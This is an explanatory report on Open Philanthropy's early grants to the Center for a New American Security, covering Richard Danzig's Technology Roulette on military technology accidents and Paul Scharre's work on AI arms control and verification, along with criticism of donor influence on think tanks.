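# Open Philanthropy's early grants to the Center for a New American Security for work on AI and national security

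## What did Open Philanthropy give CNAS, and why?

Between August 2017 and September 2021, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy made five grants totalling $902,633 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. The money supported work on the dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies pose to security. Nearly three quarters of it funded work by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Much larger grants to CNAS followed in 2022 and 2025.

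Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate proposals and recommend grants to Good Ventures, which is why Good Ventures has its own entry for one of the CNAS grants. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* traces the organisation's work on AI to 2015, when few philanthropists were interested in the subject. In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated a chance of at least 10% that, by 2036, AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A funder that believed this had reason to care what military and intelligence officials thought about AI well before they could buy such a system.

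Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, two former Pentagon officials, founded CNAS in 2007. The Hewlett Foundation's entry for a 2016 grant, *Center for a New American Security*, describes it as bipartisan, with leaders who have served in administrations of both parties. People also move from CNAS back into government. Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) counts at least 16 former affiliates who had joined the Biden administration within weeks of its start.

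Danzig was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton from 1998 to 2001, according to the profile *Center for a New American Security* on InfluenceWatch, a reference site that a conservative research group maintains. He also sat on CNAS's board. Paul Scharre, whose work Open Philanthropy began to support in 2020, is a former Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon. He directed CNAS's programme on technology and national security.

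### The five grants

Open Philanthropy gives each proposal to a grant investigator, the employee who assesses it.

| Date | Sum | Purpose | Grant investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Danzig: finish a manuscript on technological risk, hold a workshop, give about four speeches | Helen Toner |
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Danzig: take the same ideas to US officials and to national security leaders abroad | Claire Zabel |
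| October 2020 | $116,744 | Scharre: projects on AI and security | Luke Muehlhauser |
| October 2020 | $24,350 | Planning: explore possible projects on AI governance | Luke Muehlhauser |
| September 2021 | $101,187 | Working group on the risks of military AI, over 18 months | Not stated |

Danzig's two grants come to $660,352, or 73% of the total, and the three later grants come to $242,281. These figures exclude $250,000 that Open Philanthropy gave CNAS in 2021 for a report on the strategic lessons of COVID-19.

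Danzig was a paid consultant to CNAS as well as a director. CNAS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to September 2020 shows that it paid him $190,000 for consulting. Such returns report pay by calendar year, so the fee is for 2019, the year after his second grant. The grant plausibly covered much of it, but the return does not show which donors funded which fees.

### The reasons Open Philanthropy gave

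Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the first grant. Its staff broadly agreed with Danzig, in particular that the national security community should spend more time on accidents and the unforeseen effects of increasingly sophisticated technology. They also thought his experience made him a particularly good person to carry that message to the people he had worked with. Danzig had already drafted the manuscript, which covered biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as AI. The $260,000 therefore paid more for revising and publishing it, and for speeches to military and intelligence officials, than for research.

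The second grant was 50% larger than the first. Open Philanthropy's September 2018 entry, *Center for a New American Security*, describes it as a renewal and expansion. The first grant had produced *Technology Roulette*, Danzig's report on the risk of losing control of advanced technology. The entry does not give a new argument for the funding or assess how the workshop and speeches went.

Muehlhauser gave a much fuller account of what he was looking for in late 2020, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. He defined AI governance as the norms, policies, laws and institutions that will affect how AI turns out for society. He cared about "transformative AI", software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and most of all about its potential for catastrophe. Grantees did not have to share this concern, and work on nearer-term problems could qualify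 if it had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome.

Muehlhauser said the difficulty was knowing which intermediate goals would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for this doubt about whether success would do good or harm, which came on top of the usual doubt about whether a grant would succeed at all.

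In a footnote, Open Philanthropy shows how such doubt lowers a grant's expected value. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, leaving a 40% chance of no effect, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. A funder who reasons this way can accept many grants that achieve nothing, but is much less able to accept grants that might do harm.

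Muehlhauser therefore favoured research into how AI might develop and which aims were worth pursuing, along with efforts to bring capable people into the field. He would also fund training and advice for governments and companies, and advocacy for aims Open Philanthropy had come to trust, such as better methods for assuring that advanced AI systems are safe. The CNAS grants fit these priorities reasonably well, since urging officials to think harder about accidents seems less likely to do harm than campaigning for a particular law. This is an inference, because Muehlhauser illustrated his priorities with other grantees and never explained the CNAS grants individually.

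Muehlhauser listed a 2018 piece by Danzig and a 2019 piece by Scharre among the work he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome. Both pieces are about managing competition in AI to avoid catastrophic accidents. Muehlhauser added that each item on the list had presumably helped only very slightly, and that some doubt usually remained about whether it had helped or harmed. Scharre's piece predates any grant for his work, and Danzig's manuscript also came before the funding.

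His model of success was the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid for securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. Two foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had funded a task force on the danger from these weapons. Ash Carter, later Secretary of Defense, and his co-authors wrote its report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators introduced their bill later that year, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads. This is very close to what a funder might hope for from a think tank grant, in which a respected expert writes a short report and presents it to the right people.

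The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Muehlhauser chose it for its success and did not estimate how many similar reports had led nowhere. An Open Philanthropy footnote also quotes a memoir in which Carter and William Perry write that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. Even in this case, it is uncertain how much difference the foundations' money made. Muehlhauser conceded that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as effective in AI governance, but he defended the attempt as "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures in pursuit of a rare large success.

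### What the public record leaves out

Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the grants give little basis for judging them against their aims. Its October 2020 entry, *Center for a New American Security*, has one sentence on purpose, which states that the $116,744 will support work by Scharre on projects related to AI and security. It doesn't specify the projects, how long the work will last or how to judge its success. The description of the planning grant also has a single sentence, about exploring possible projects.

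Open Philanthropy gave a little more detail about the 2021 grant. It described a group of technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe who would look into confidence-building measures for military AI. These are steps that states take to avoid war by accident or misunderstanding, such as setting up a hotline or giving advance notice of an exercise. Open Philanthropy did not specify how many experts would meet or what would become of their proposals. Only the first of the five grants came with outputs that an outsider could count.

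The subject of the Danzig grants is less clear than the later record suggests. Open Philanthropy filed them under global catastrophic risks in general, and the other three grants under risks from advanced AI. But its 2020 list of 37 grants with some bearing on AI governance put all four CNAS grants made by then in the top category, for grants with more than 90% of the money going to AI governance. Muehlhauser warned that these shares were guesses. Counting the whole $660,352 as spending on AI relies on an estimate made two to three years after the grants.

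Some brevity is reasonable for small sums, since a $24,350 planning grant doesn't need a long justification. Politeness might be another reason for the brevity, because CNAS staff reviewed the entries for the first four grants before publication. But politeness cannot be the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy gave another think tank's staff the same right of review and still published a frank list of doubts about that think tank.

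### The comparison with Georgetown's CSET

That think tank was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In January 2019, four months after the second Danzig grant, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch it. That is about 61 times the total of the five early CNAS grants. The average of $11 million a year roughly equals CNAS's entire revenue in the year to September 2020.

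Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* entry covers the grant's background, the case for it, its goals and its risks. Citing *Technology Roulette*, the case starts from the same worry as the Danzig grants, that national security circles pay too much attention to technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. Open Philanthropy had already said in 2017 that it agreed with Danzig, so the citation does not show that he changed its mind. The grants also involved some of the same people. Toner, who investigated the first Danzig grant, had become CSET's director of strategy, and Muehlhauser investigated the CSET grant before he took on those for CNAS.

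Open Philanthropy had substantial doubts about funding CSET. It might be too early for anyone to give useful advice about advanced AI, and a new centre could draw attention to the subject and lead to premature regulation. Much also depended on CSET's director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. If he left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support. Open Philanthropy gave a fuller argument for funding CSET than for funding CNAS, but the stated goals for CSET were activities such as writing briefings and training staff and, as with CNAS, included no measure of success.

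Open Philanthropy funded Danzig's work at CNAS, an established think tank. He already had a manuscript, contacts and an affiliation that officials recognized, so the money could take effect quickly and the loss would be small if nobody listened. But such a grant leaves little behind, because the institution can turn to other subjects when the money ends. The funder also has no control over the institution's reputation, which can suffer for reasons unrelated to the work. In 2026, according to InfluenceWatch, the Defense Department announced that it would limit its ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS.

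With CSET, Open Philanthropy paid for a new institution with its own data scientists, China analysts and young staff who might later enter government. This provided a lasting capacity that the founders could build around the funder's concerns from the start, but it is expensive to maintain. Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing the total to $101.9 million. The CNAS grants look more like a small addition to this strategy than an alternative to it. Soon after CSET's launch, Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put the funder's giving on AI risk at over $110 million, and Danzig's grants amount to less than 1% of that.

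### CNAS's other donors

The early grants were also a small share of CNAS's funding. CNAS received $58.2 million in contributions over the five financial years to September 2020, according to its tax return, with annual totals between $7.5 million and $14.6 million. The Danzig grants, the only early grants made in that period, equal 1.1% of the total. The other three came in the next financial year and equal about 2% of that year's revenue. Even in Scharre's programme, which spent $1.4 million in the year to September 2020, a grant of $116,744 would have covered only about a month of spending.

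Two other foundations each gave CNAS a grant that exceeds all five of Open Philanthropy's early grants. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $1 million in general support in 2016, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Center for a New American Security* page lists $1.3 million over three years from 2018.

CNAS publishes its donors in size bands, and InfluenceWatch reproduces the list for the 2020 financial year. Four donors are in the top band, $500,000 and above: the arms maker Northrop Grumman, the State Department, the Quadrivium Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Two Pentagon offices gave between $250,000 and $499,999 each. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Lockheed Martin and the Japanese embassy are in the band that starts at $100,000, while Amazon Web Services, Palantir and Raytheon gave somewhat less. Open Philanthropy made CNAS no grant that year and is not on the list. In CNAS's list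 for the year to September 2024, after the first of the large follow-on grants, Open Philanthropy is in the top band with Amazon, Microsoft and Northrop Grumman.

The Center for International Policy, a research group critical of military spending, added up what the US government and defence contractors gave to 50 think tanks from 2014 to 2019. CNAS ranked second with at least $8.9 million, far behind the RAND Corporation, which received more than $1 billion. Averaged over the six years, CNAS's total is roughly an eighth of its usual annual contributions. The Quincy Institute, which argues for a more restrained foreign policy, found that CNAS received $6.6 million from Pentagon contractors from 2019 to 2023, second only to the Atlantic Council.

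### Criticism of donor influence, and the replies

Critics argue that money on this scale shapes what CNAS recommends. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises appointments to government, makes the most specific case in *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest" At Top National Security Think* (2021). In 2018 a CNAS report suggested that the Air Force buy another 50 to 75 B-21 bombers, without disclosing that the bomber's maker, Northrop Grumman, was among the think tank's largest donors. The Revolving Door Project valued the extra sales at $33 billion to $49 billion. In a second case, the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the rules on drone exports. CNAS then published some of the findings in a report that urged Washington to loosen those rules, without naming the client.

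Neither example proves that a donor changed an author's mind. One of the project's two authors, writing in Responsible Statecraft, left open whether companies fund think tanks that already agree with them or think tanks come to agree with their funders. Flournoy had said in 2014 that "every funder has intent", and that a think tank must keep that intent from biasing its analysis. The complaint about disclosure holds in either case, because a reader of the bomber report needed to know about Northrop Grumman to judge it.

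When asked for comment, a CNAS spokesman pointed to the published donor list and the policy on intellectual independence. Under its current rules, CNAS takes no institutional positions and keeps sole editorial control of its work. It accepts each gift by a letter that makes this control a condition, and it names its donors once a year, with occasional exceptions for individuals who wish to stay anonymous. These rules protect against a donor who wants to rewrite a draft. They do less to limit donors' influence over the choice of subject, since CNAS also undertakes to spend money as its donors wish and tells prospective corporate partners that they will "shape strategic policy conversations". The annual list also doesn't show who paid for a given report.

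Open Philanthropy's spending in Washington has drawn criticism. In October 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) discussed a Politico report that the funder was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led the work on AI legislation each had such a fellow. Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies sooner. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government, had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

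These articles concern fellowships, which put people inside government. The CNAS grants did not do that, though they paid a former official to raise the funder's concerns with serving officials. Lazzaro also compared the programme to corporate lobbying and stressed commercial motives, which fits a foundation less well than a company like Northrop Grumman. The newsletter mentioned ties to OpenAI and Anthropic but described no way in which the fellows' work had earned the funder money. The charge about the agenda is harder to dismiss, because a wealthy donor who funds work on one set of worries draws more attention to them, even if every author is sincere.

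Open Philanthropy's general answer, as Berger and Oehlsen give it, is that it has funded many people who disagree with it and with one another. They cite two groups of grantees that reached opposing conclusions on whether language models help people to make biological weapons. This is a fair description of a large portfolio, but it works less well as a defence of the first CNAS grant, for which Open Philanthropy gave agreement with Danzig as its main reason. A better defence of that grant is that Open Philanthropy published the sum, the recipient and its own sympathies, so that readers of Danzig's work could take them into account.

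## What did the grants for Richard Danzig's work produce?

The main product of Danzig's two grants is *Technology Roulette*, a report CNAS published on 30 May 2018, nine months after the first grant. Danzig wrote it for the American national security community. His central prediction is that the United States will, on a number of occasions, lose control of military technology it has created.

### The argument of *Technology Roulette*

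Danzig accepts that the US military has good reasons to want better technology than any potential adversary. He objects to the assumption that superiority is the same as security, because a country can be ahead of every rival and still suffer great harm from its own systems.

Danzig uses experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks to judge what to expect from AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems. The complexity of these newer technologies gives them more ways to fail, their opacity hides faults from operators, and their novelty means that nobody has had time to learn where the faults are. They also interact, so a fault in one system can spread to others. He therefore expects accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which are unintended behaviours that arise when many parts interact.

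Deterrence does not help with most of this, because the threat of retaliation may persuade an enemy not to attack but cannot fix a faulty program or stop a laboratory leak.

Danzig then argues that pursuing superiority makes accidents more likely. New technology almost always spreads soon after its invention, often to countries that spend less on safety and have lower standards. Each new owner can have its own accidents and adds to the ways systems can interact. For example, using numbers that are not Danzig's, two militaries form one pair whose systems might interact badly, five form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. A biological or digital virus that escapes from one country can harm all the others.

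Danzig thinks nobody can reliably estimate these risks, and he sees no way to eliminate them or even stop them from growing. He thinks the military can still have fewer accidents than it otherwise would and limit the damage from those that still happen.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Pentagon officials often answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who makes the final decision to use lethal force. Danzig thinks this safeguard has little value and is becoming less useful. *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), a Breaking Defense article based on an interview with him, explains that pilots and ships' captains rarely see the enemy directly. Computers combine data from radar, sonar and satellites and show them the result. Because the person making the decision depends on the machine for the facts, that person is not an independent check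 on it.

The article adds an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British jet as hostile, the operator did not override it in time, and both crewmen died. The US Army then ordered its batteries off automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and a US Navy pilot was killed.

Danzig's own example is the outbreak of the First World War. The great powers of 1914 had never used railways, telegraphs, quick-firing artillery and large bureaucracies for calling up troops together on such a scale. Whoever mobilised first would have an advantage, so each government felt pressure to move before its rivals. Germany's plans were so intricate that nobody could change them quickly. When the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia but not France, his generals said no, because the change would throw the army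 into chaos. The Kaiser was in the loop and had the authority to decide, but the system left him no usable option.

The case shows very well how a leader can keep the formal power to decide but lose any real choice. It is a weaker example of an accident, since the German plan did roughly what it was designed to do, and historians still dispute how much the plans mattered compared with what the leaders wanted. The case can also support the opposite view of AI. As Breaking Defense notes, software that could rewrite a war plan in hours might have given the Kaiser the choice he asked for. The danger would then be a plan too complex for the people approving it to understand.

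### The recommendations

The report makes five recommendations. According to its executive summary, the military should assume that accidents and sabotage will happen, and should shift some of its effort from preparing for hostile acts to preparing for unintended ones. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should also design systems to fail less harmfully and recover more easily, as well as to perform well. Danzig wants this done at the design stage because the insecurity of today's computer networks shows how expensive it is to fix a technology once everyone depends on it.

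Danzig's most demanding advice is to help opponents control their own technology. He proposes agreed systems for reporting accidents, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. He argues that this is in America's own interest, because a pathogen or a malfunctioning AI system that a rival releases by mistake could do as much harm in America as in the rival's own country.

In the interview, Danzig suggested that designers can build in off switches, as the makers of the Stuxnet computer worm did when they set it to shut down after a certain time. He also said agencies can ask "red teams" of outsiders to look for weaknesses, and should assume that rivals will steal or copy whatever they build. The report reprints a checklist that Jason Matheny was using at IARPA, the intelligence research agency he ran before CSET. Before starting a programme, staff had to estimate how soon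 a rival state or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon. They also had to consider whether the United States would regret having developed it if it leaked, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the work. Because IARPA already had this checklist, it is evidence that some officials shared Danzig's concerns before he published, not that he persuaded them.

### How well the argument holds up

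Danzig's point about deterrence is the hardest to dispute, and later scholarship goes further. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a journal roundtable, argues that new technologies and their spread are undermining the assumptions on which deterrence rests.

Danzig's pessimism about controlling the risks is easier to question. Aviation, one of his own comparisons, became far safer even as it spread around the world. *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence* (Reichberg 2024) gives a military example, the Aegis system that defends ships against missiles. Aegis runs mainly on an older, well-understood form of AI, and after years of testing and better training, its benefits outweigh its known risks. Reichberg was responding to another author's book, but the example also counts against Danzig's claim. Danzig could fairly reply that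 machine learning is much more opaque than Aegis, and that an enemy will do things in battle that no test included.

Saying that nobody can estimate the risks also leaves a commander with no way to work out how much military advantage to give up for how much safety. Reichberg suggests that better surveillance, more precise targeting and less harm to civilians might justify the risks of military AI, provided that the enemy's technology is not as good. On Danzig's account, that condition will not hold for long.

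The competing argument is that the United States must field AI faster than its rivals. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes this case carefully, and only for decisions in which speed is becoming decisive. It argues that an adversary that lets machines observe, decide and act without human approval will move faster than a force that waits for a person. Danzig's doubts about the value of a human in the loop support this argument more than he might like, because if human approval does little good, little is lost by removing it.

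Danzig would instead build the safeguards into the machine, where they do not slow it down in battle but do delay its deployment. Reichberg cites the head of a Norwegian defence company, who estimates that testing an advanced military system can take more than eight years, and warns that states may cut testing short for fear of falling behind. A race therefore threatens the safeguard Danzig relies on most, which is why his advice about opponents matters so much to the argument.

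Governments will also find this advice the hardest to follow. Reichberg cites *Technology Roulette* in support of agreements between states, and thinks they could agree on safety because they all want to protect their own troops and citizens. But he considered Russia highly unlikely to take part, and said the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had largely broken down. He says a state can take a more modest step without a treaty by publishing its criteria for testing AI weapons, so that other states know they will not fall behind by being equally careful.

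Danzig cites nuclear arms control as his precedent and credits it with helping to keep the number of nuclear powers at nine, when many experts in the 1960s had expected dozens. He told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons were comparatively easy to control because they cannot copy themselves or alter their own code. The precedent shows that enemies can cooperate on safety, but it is weak evidence that they could verify an agreement on software.

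### What Danzig promised and what he delivered

Danzig finished the manuscript, as the first grant had paid him to do. The best-documented event is its launch at CNAS on 4 June 2018, which Paul Scharre hosted. CNAS lists three speakers besides Danzig: James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Jeff Alstott, a programme manager at IARPA; and Valerie Browning, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. IARPA and DARPA were a good audience for Danzig's message because they fund the kind of technology that worried him.

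The launch might count as one of the roughly four speeches Danzig was also due to give. Neither CNAS's pages on the report nor Open Philanthropy's description of the second grant mentions the workshop or the other speeches.

The record of the second grant, for outreach at home and abroad, is even more limited, and there is no public list of whom Danzig met. The clearest evidence of work abroad is two talks at Oxford in May 2019. The first was a lecture on technological change in general, which the University of Oxford's *The Character & Consequences of Today’s Technology Tsunami* (2019) page describes as free and open to the public. Two days later, according to the university's *Technology Roulette* page, Danzig discussed the report itself with three academics. The Center for the Governance of AI, a research group concerned with the long-term effects of advanced AI, organised both talks.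 Its members needed little persuading that the subject mattered, and they were not the national security leaders whom the grant was meant to reach.

Danzig also discussed the spread of online weapons on a podcast with Kara Frederick of CNAS, and Podchaser's entry for the episode lists the report as further reading.

The grant may have produced more than the public record shows. According to his Oxford biography, Danzig mainly consulted for the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department in those years, and people in that position usually brief officials in private. The thin record makes it hard to assess the grant or to separate the outreach that Open Philanthropy paid for from conversations Danzig would have had anyway as a consultant.

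### Would the report have appeared without the grant?

Open Philanthropy described Danzig's manuscript as "already-drafted" in 2017, but wrote a year later that the grant had "allowed" him to produce *Technology Roulette*. Both statements can be true if producing the report meant revising and publishing it, but the later one implies a larger role for the grant than the earlier one supports.

The published report covers much the same range as the draft, so the money did not lead Danzig to the subject. He was on CNAS's board, so he already had a publisher, and he had written about technology and uncertainty before in *Driving in the Dark*, a paper that is still assigned to students. The report would probably have come out in some form without Open Philanthropy. The grant may have made it better, earlier or more widely read. If it made a real difference, it most likely did so through the launch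 and the speeches. The second grant paid only for outreach, so what it changed depends entirely on meetings that left almost no public record.

Others were also starting to make the case. In the CSET policy brief *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that malfunctions would do more damage as machine learning spread, and suggested policies to reduce the risk. Helen Toner had investigated Danzig's first grant.

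### Danzig's later work

CSET, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, published Danzig's next major paper on AI. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Danzig (2022) compares intelligent machines, bureaucracies and markets as human inventions for handling more information than a person can. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs, such as bits, entries on a form or prices, and then looks for patterns in them. Experience with bureaucracies and markets can therefore help to predict how intelligent machines will behave. *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 essay partly about the same comparison, discussed the paper after the essayist had met Danzig at a dinner.

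The comparison also extends his argument about human control. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he described a president with 30 minutes to respond to a reported nuclear attack. Satellites detect the launch and models interpret the data, so machines may have largely shaped the decision before the president makes it. He said people already exaggerate how much they decide for themselves.

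The interview was prompted by a paper Danzig wrote for RAND, a large research organisation on whose board he sits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, Danzig (2025) warns that the US government is badly prepared for the effect of AI on cybersecurity. RAND published the paper, and the abstract lists no outside funder, so there is no basis for crediting the paper to the CNAS grants.

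Danzig had warned against relying on technological superiority, so it seems at first like a reversal that he was now urging the Pentagon to hurry. He told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI: "What they need to do is to get ..." AI automates both the defence of software and attacks on it, so whoever uses it first gains a large but brief advantage. Danzig wanted more AI expertise among senior officials, closer ties with AI companies and much more attention to cyber operations, which he thought the armed services neglected because none of them specialises in the field.

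In 2018 Danzig argued that a technological lead gives little lasting safety because rivals soon catch up. In 2025 he still expected them to catch up quickly, and concluded that the United States should therefore use a lead while it lasts. He also still worried about accidents. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack, he said, the victim might not know whether the attack was deliberate, a malfunction or an escape from a laboratory.

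His two proposed uses for a lead fare very differently by the standards of *Technology Roulette*. Repairing one's own software before anyone attacks it is purely defensive and also lowers the risk of accidents. Hiding means of attack in an opponent's systems as a deterrent does badly on the IARPA checklist, because hidden code can leak and an opponent who finds it may take it for preparation for war.

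Part of the paper soon became outdated. A comment published with the interview notes that Danzig had been somewhat cautious about AI's ability to exploit weaknesses in software, and that in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a state-backed espionage campaign that used AI for this purpose. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US National Academies also called for urgent improvements, including better software, faster responses and more sharing of information about threats across society. Their experts expected AI to increase the danger in the near term but, with enough investment and coordination, to strengthen security in the long run. Their recommendations are closer to the defensive half of Danzig's advice than to the race for a first-mover advantage.

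## What did the grants for Paul Scharre's work produce?

The clearest product of the grants for Scharre's work is *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report on whether states could agree to limit the military use of AI. Scharre and Lamberth credit Open Philanthropy with supporting the report "in part". CNAS published it in October 2022, two years after the first grant for Scharre's projects.

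Several funders supported closely related work in Scharre's programme, so a report's subject and date are not enough to show who paid for it. It is safer to count a report as a product of the grants only if the report, its authors or its project page credits Open Philanthropy. This test will miss anything that Open Philanthropy supported without public credit, but it helps prevent mistakes such as naming Open Philanthropy as the funder of CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Scharre co-wrote that report, and it came out three months after the 2020 grant, but Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for it. Similarly, the date of Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* is not enough to link it to the grant.

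Even the arms control report can't be tied to a particular grant with certainty. Its acknowledgement does not specify one, and by October 2022 Open Philanthropy had also funded the working group on military AI and made the first of its large follow-on grants. The 2020 grant is the most likely source, because the follow-on grant was only three months old and the report's dozens of pages of historical cases probably took longer than that to produce. The phrase "in part" in the acknowledgement suggests that the report also had other funding, perhaps from CNAS's general funds.

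### Why some weapons bans hold

When the report came out, some campaigners wanted to ban AI weapons outright, while sceptics thought AI too widespread and too useful for any such agreement to work. To assess whether one could, Scharre and Lamberth compare past attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the missile treaties of the Cold War. They count an attempt as a success only if it restrained what states did, even if the restraint was unspoken. A treaty that states signed and then ignored counts as a failure.

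Scharre and Lamberth build on the work of two legal scholars. Sean Watts had identified six characteristics that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and Rebecca Crootof had listed eight factors that affect whether a ban succeeds. Scharre and Lamberth reduce these to desirability (how much states want a limit) and feasibility (whether a limit can work).

The desirability of arms control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and danger to the political order or to stability in a crisis. The medieval Church condemned the crossbow, probably because it let a commoner with little training kill an armoured knight, but the ban failed within decades because the crossbow was too useful. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, yet states have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons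 because they are decisive. Gas has some value too, since troops fighting in masks move slowly and shoot badly, but most states decided that this was not worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation.

An agreement's feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether states can check on one another, and how many states must take part. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to matter very little, and fear that the enemy will respond in kind matters much more. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

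The ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently does well on most of these points. Armies give up little, because they may still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy briefly and have a similar effect in battle. The rule is also clear, and it is based on the weapon's purpose, so it stays current when laser technology changes. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed, but the ban has held anyway, even though its convention has no formal inspections.

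The attempt to control submarines failed. Prize law, which European states had developed over centuries, required a warship that attacked merchant vessels to provide for the safety of their crews. A submarine could obey only by surfacing, which made it easy to attack, and it was very effective at sinking ships when it stayed hidden. States showed some restraint at first but abandoned it when they found how hard the rules were to follow in wartime.

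Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have succeeded where rules about their use failed. That suggestion fits their finding that simple bans last longer than complicated rules, but it is harder to reconcile with their view that military value matters most, because a navy that would not risk its submarines to obey prize law had even less reason to give them up.

The submarine case also shows a weakness in the model, which gives no way to calculate how horrible a weapon must be to outweigh its military value. States often learn how useful or horrible a weapon is only by using it, and the paper acknowledges that the way they come to see a weapon as inhumane is "not always logical". The model is therefore better for explaining why old agreements held or collapsed than for predicting whether new ones will hold.

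### What the model implies for military AI

AI as a whole does badly on this model. Armed forces can use it for anything from maintaining vehicles to choosing targets, so a promise of "no AI" would be about as vague as a promise of "no industrialization" would have been in the late 19th century. The technology is widely available, so many states would have to join an agreement. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a bomb guided by AI can look exactly like one that isn't.

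Scharre and Lamberth are most useful on this problem of checking compliance. One option is to let inspectors examine a weapon's software, but a state could install a different version as soon as they left, far more quickly than it could build new missiles. Continuous monitoring of the software might solve this one day.

States could instead limit features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, range or payload. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, however simple the software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily tell which ones had nuclear warheads. The drawback is that states would also give up weapons that don't worry anyone.

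A third possibility is to regulate how a system behaves, such as how closely an autonomous ship may approach another vessel. Other navies could see whether the ship kept its distance, even though they could not read its code. This would not work for AI inside a nuclear command system, because rivals cannot observe its behavior.

Finally, states could control the chips that AI needs. Production depends on a few suppliers, and in 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. Scharre and Lamberth warn that such controls can also push a country to build its own chip industry, which would make the technology harder to control later. In 2022 they were unsure how long AI laboratories would keep spending heavily on computing power. That spending has since grown enormously, which makes chip controls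 more promising for the largest models, but probably not for the small programs that can steer a drone.

"Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control" concludes that a ban on all military AI is probably impossible, but that states may be able to limit particular uses. It recommends talks at every level that include AI engineers, better measures of how fast AI is advancing and spreading, and careful use of export controls, rather than any one agreement. It predicts slow progress. The leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, and many of the resulting agreements failed in wartime.

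This advice is cautious and isn't presented as especially new. But Danzig had called for agreements with opponents without settling how anyone could verify one about software, and Scharre and Lamberth offer a partial answer, which is to regulate things that other states can observe.

### What Carnegie paid for

Carnegie had supported CNAS since at least 2012. It made a grant in 2015 for work on how disruptive technologies might affect stability between the United States and Russia, and a two-year grant in September 2018 for work on AI and international security.

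That grant paid for workshops, commissioned papers and reports. The papers listed on CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project* page include ones on how an enemy might fool military AI, on machine learning in nuclear communications and on Russia's AI strategy. The January 2021 report, which Scharre wrote with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, came out of the same project. They credit Carnegie in the report, and Scharre did so again at an event that March, according to CNAS's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021).

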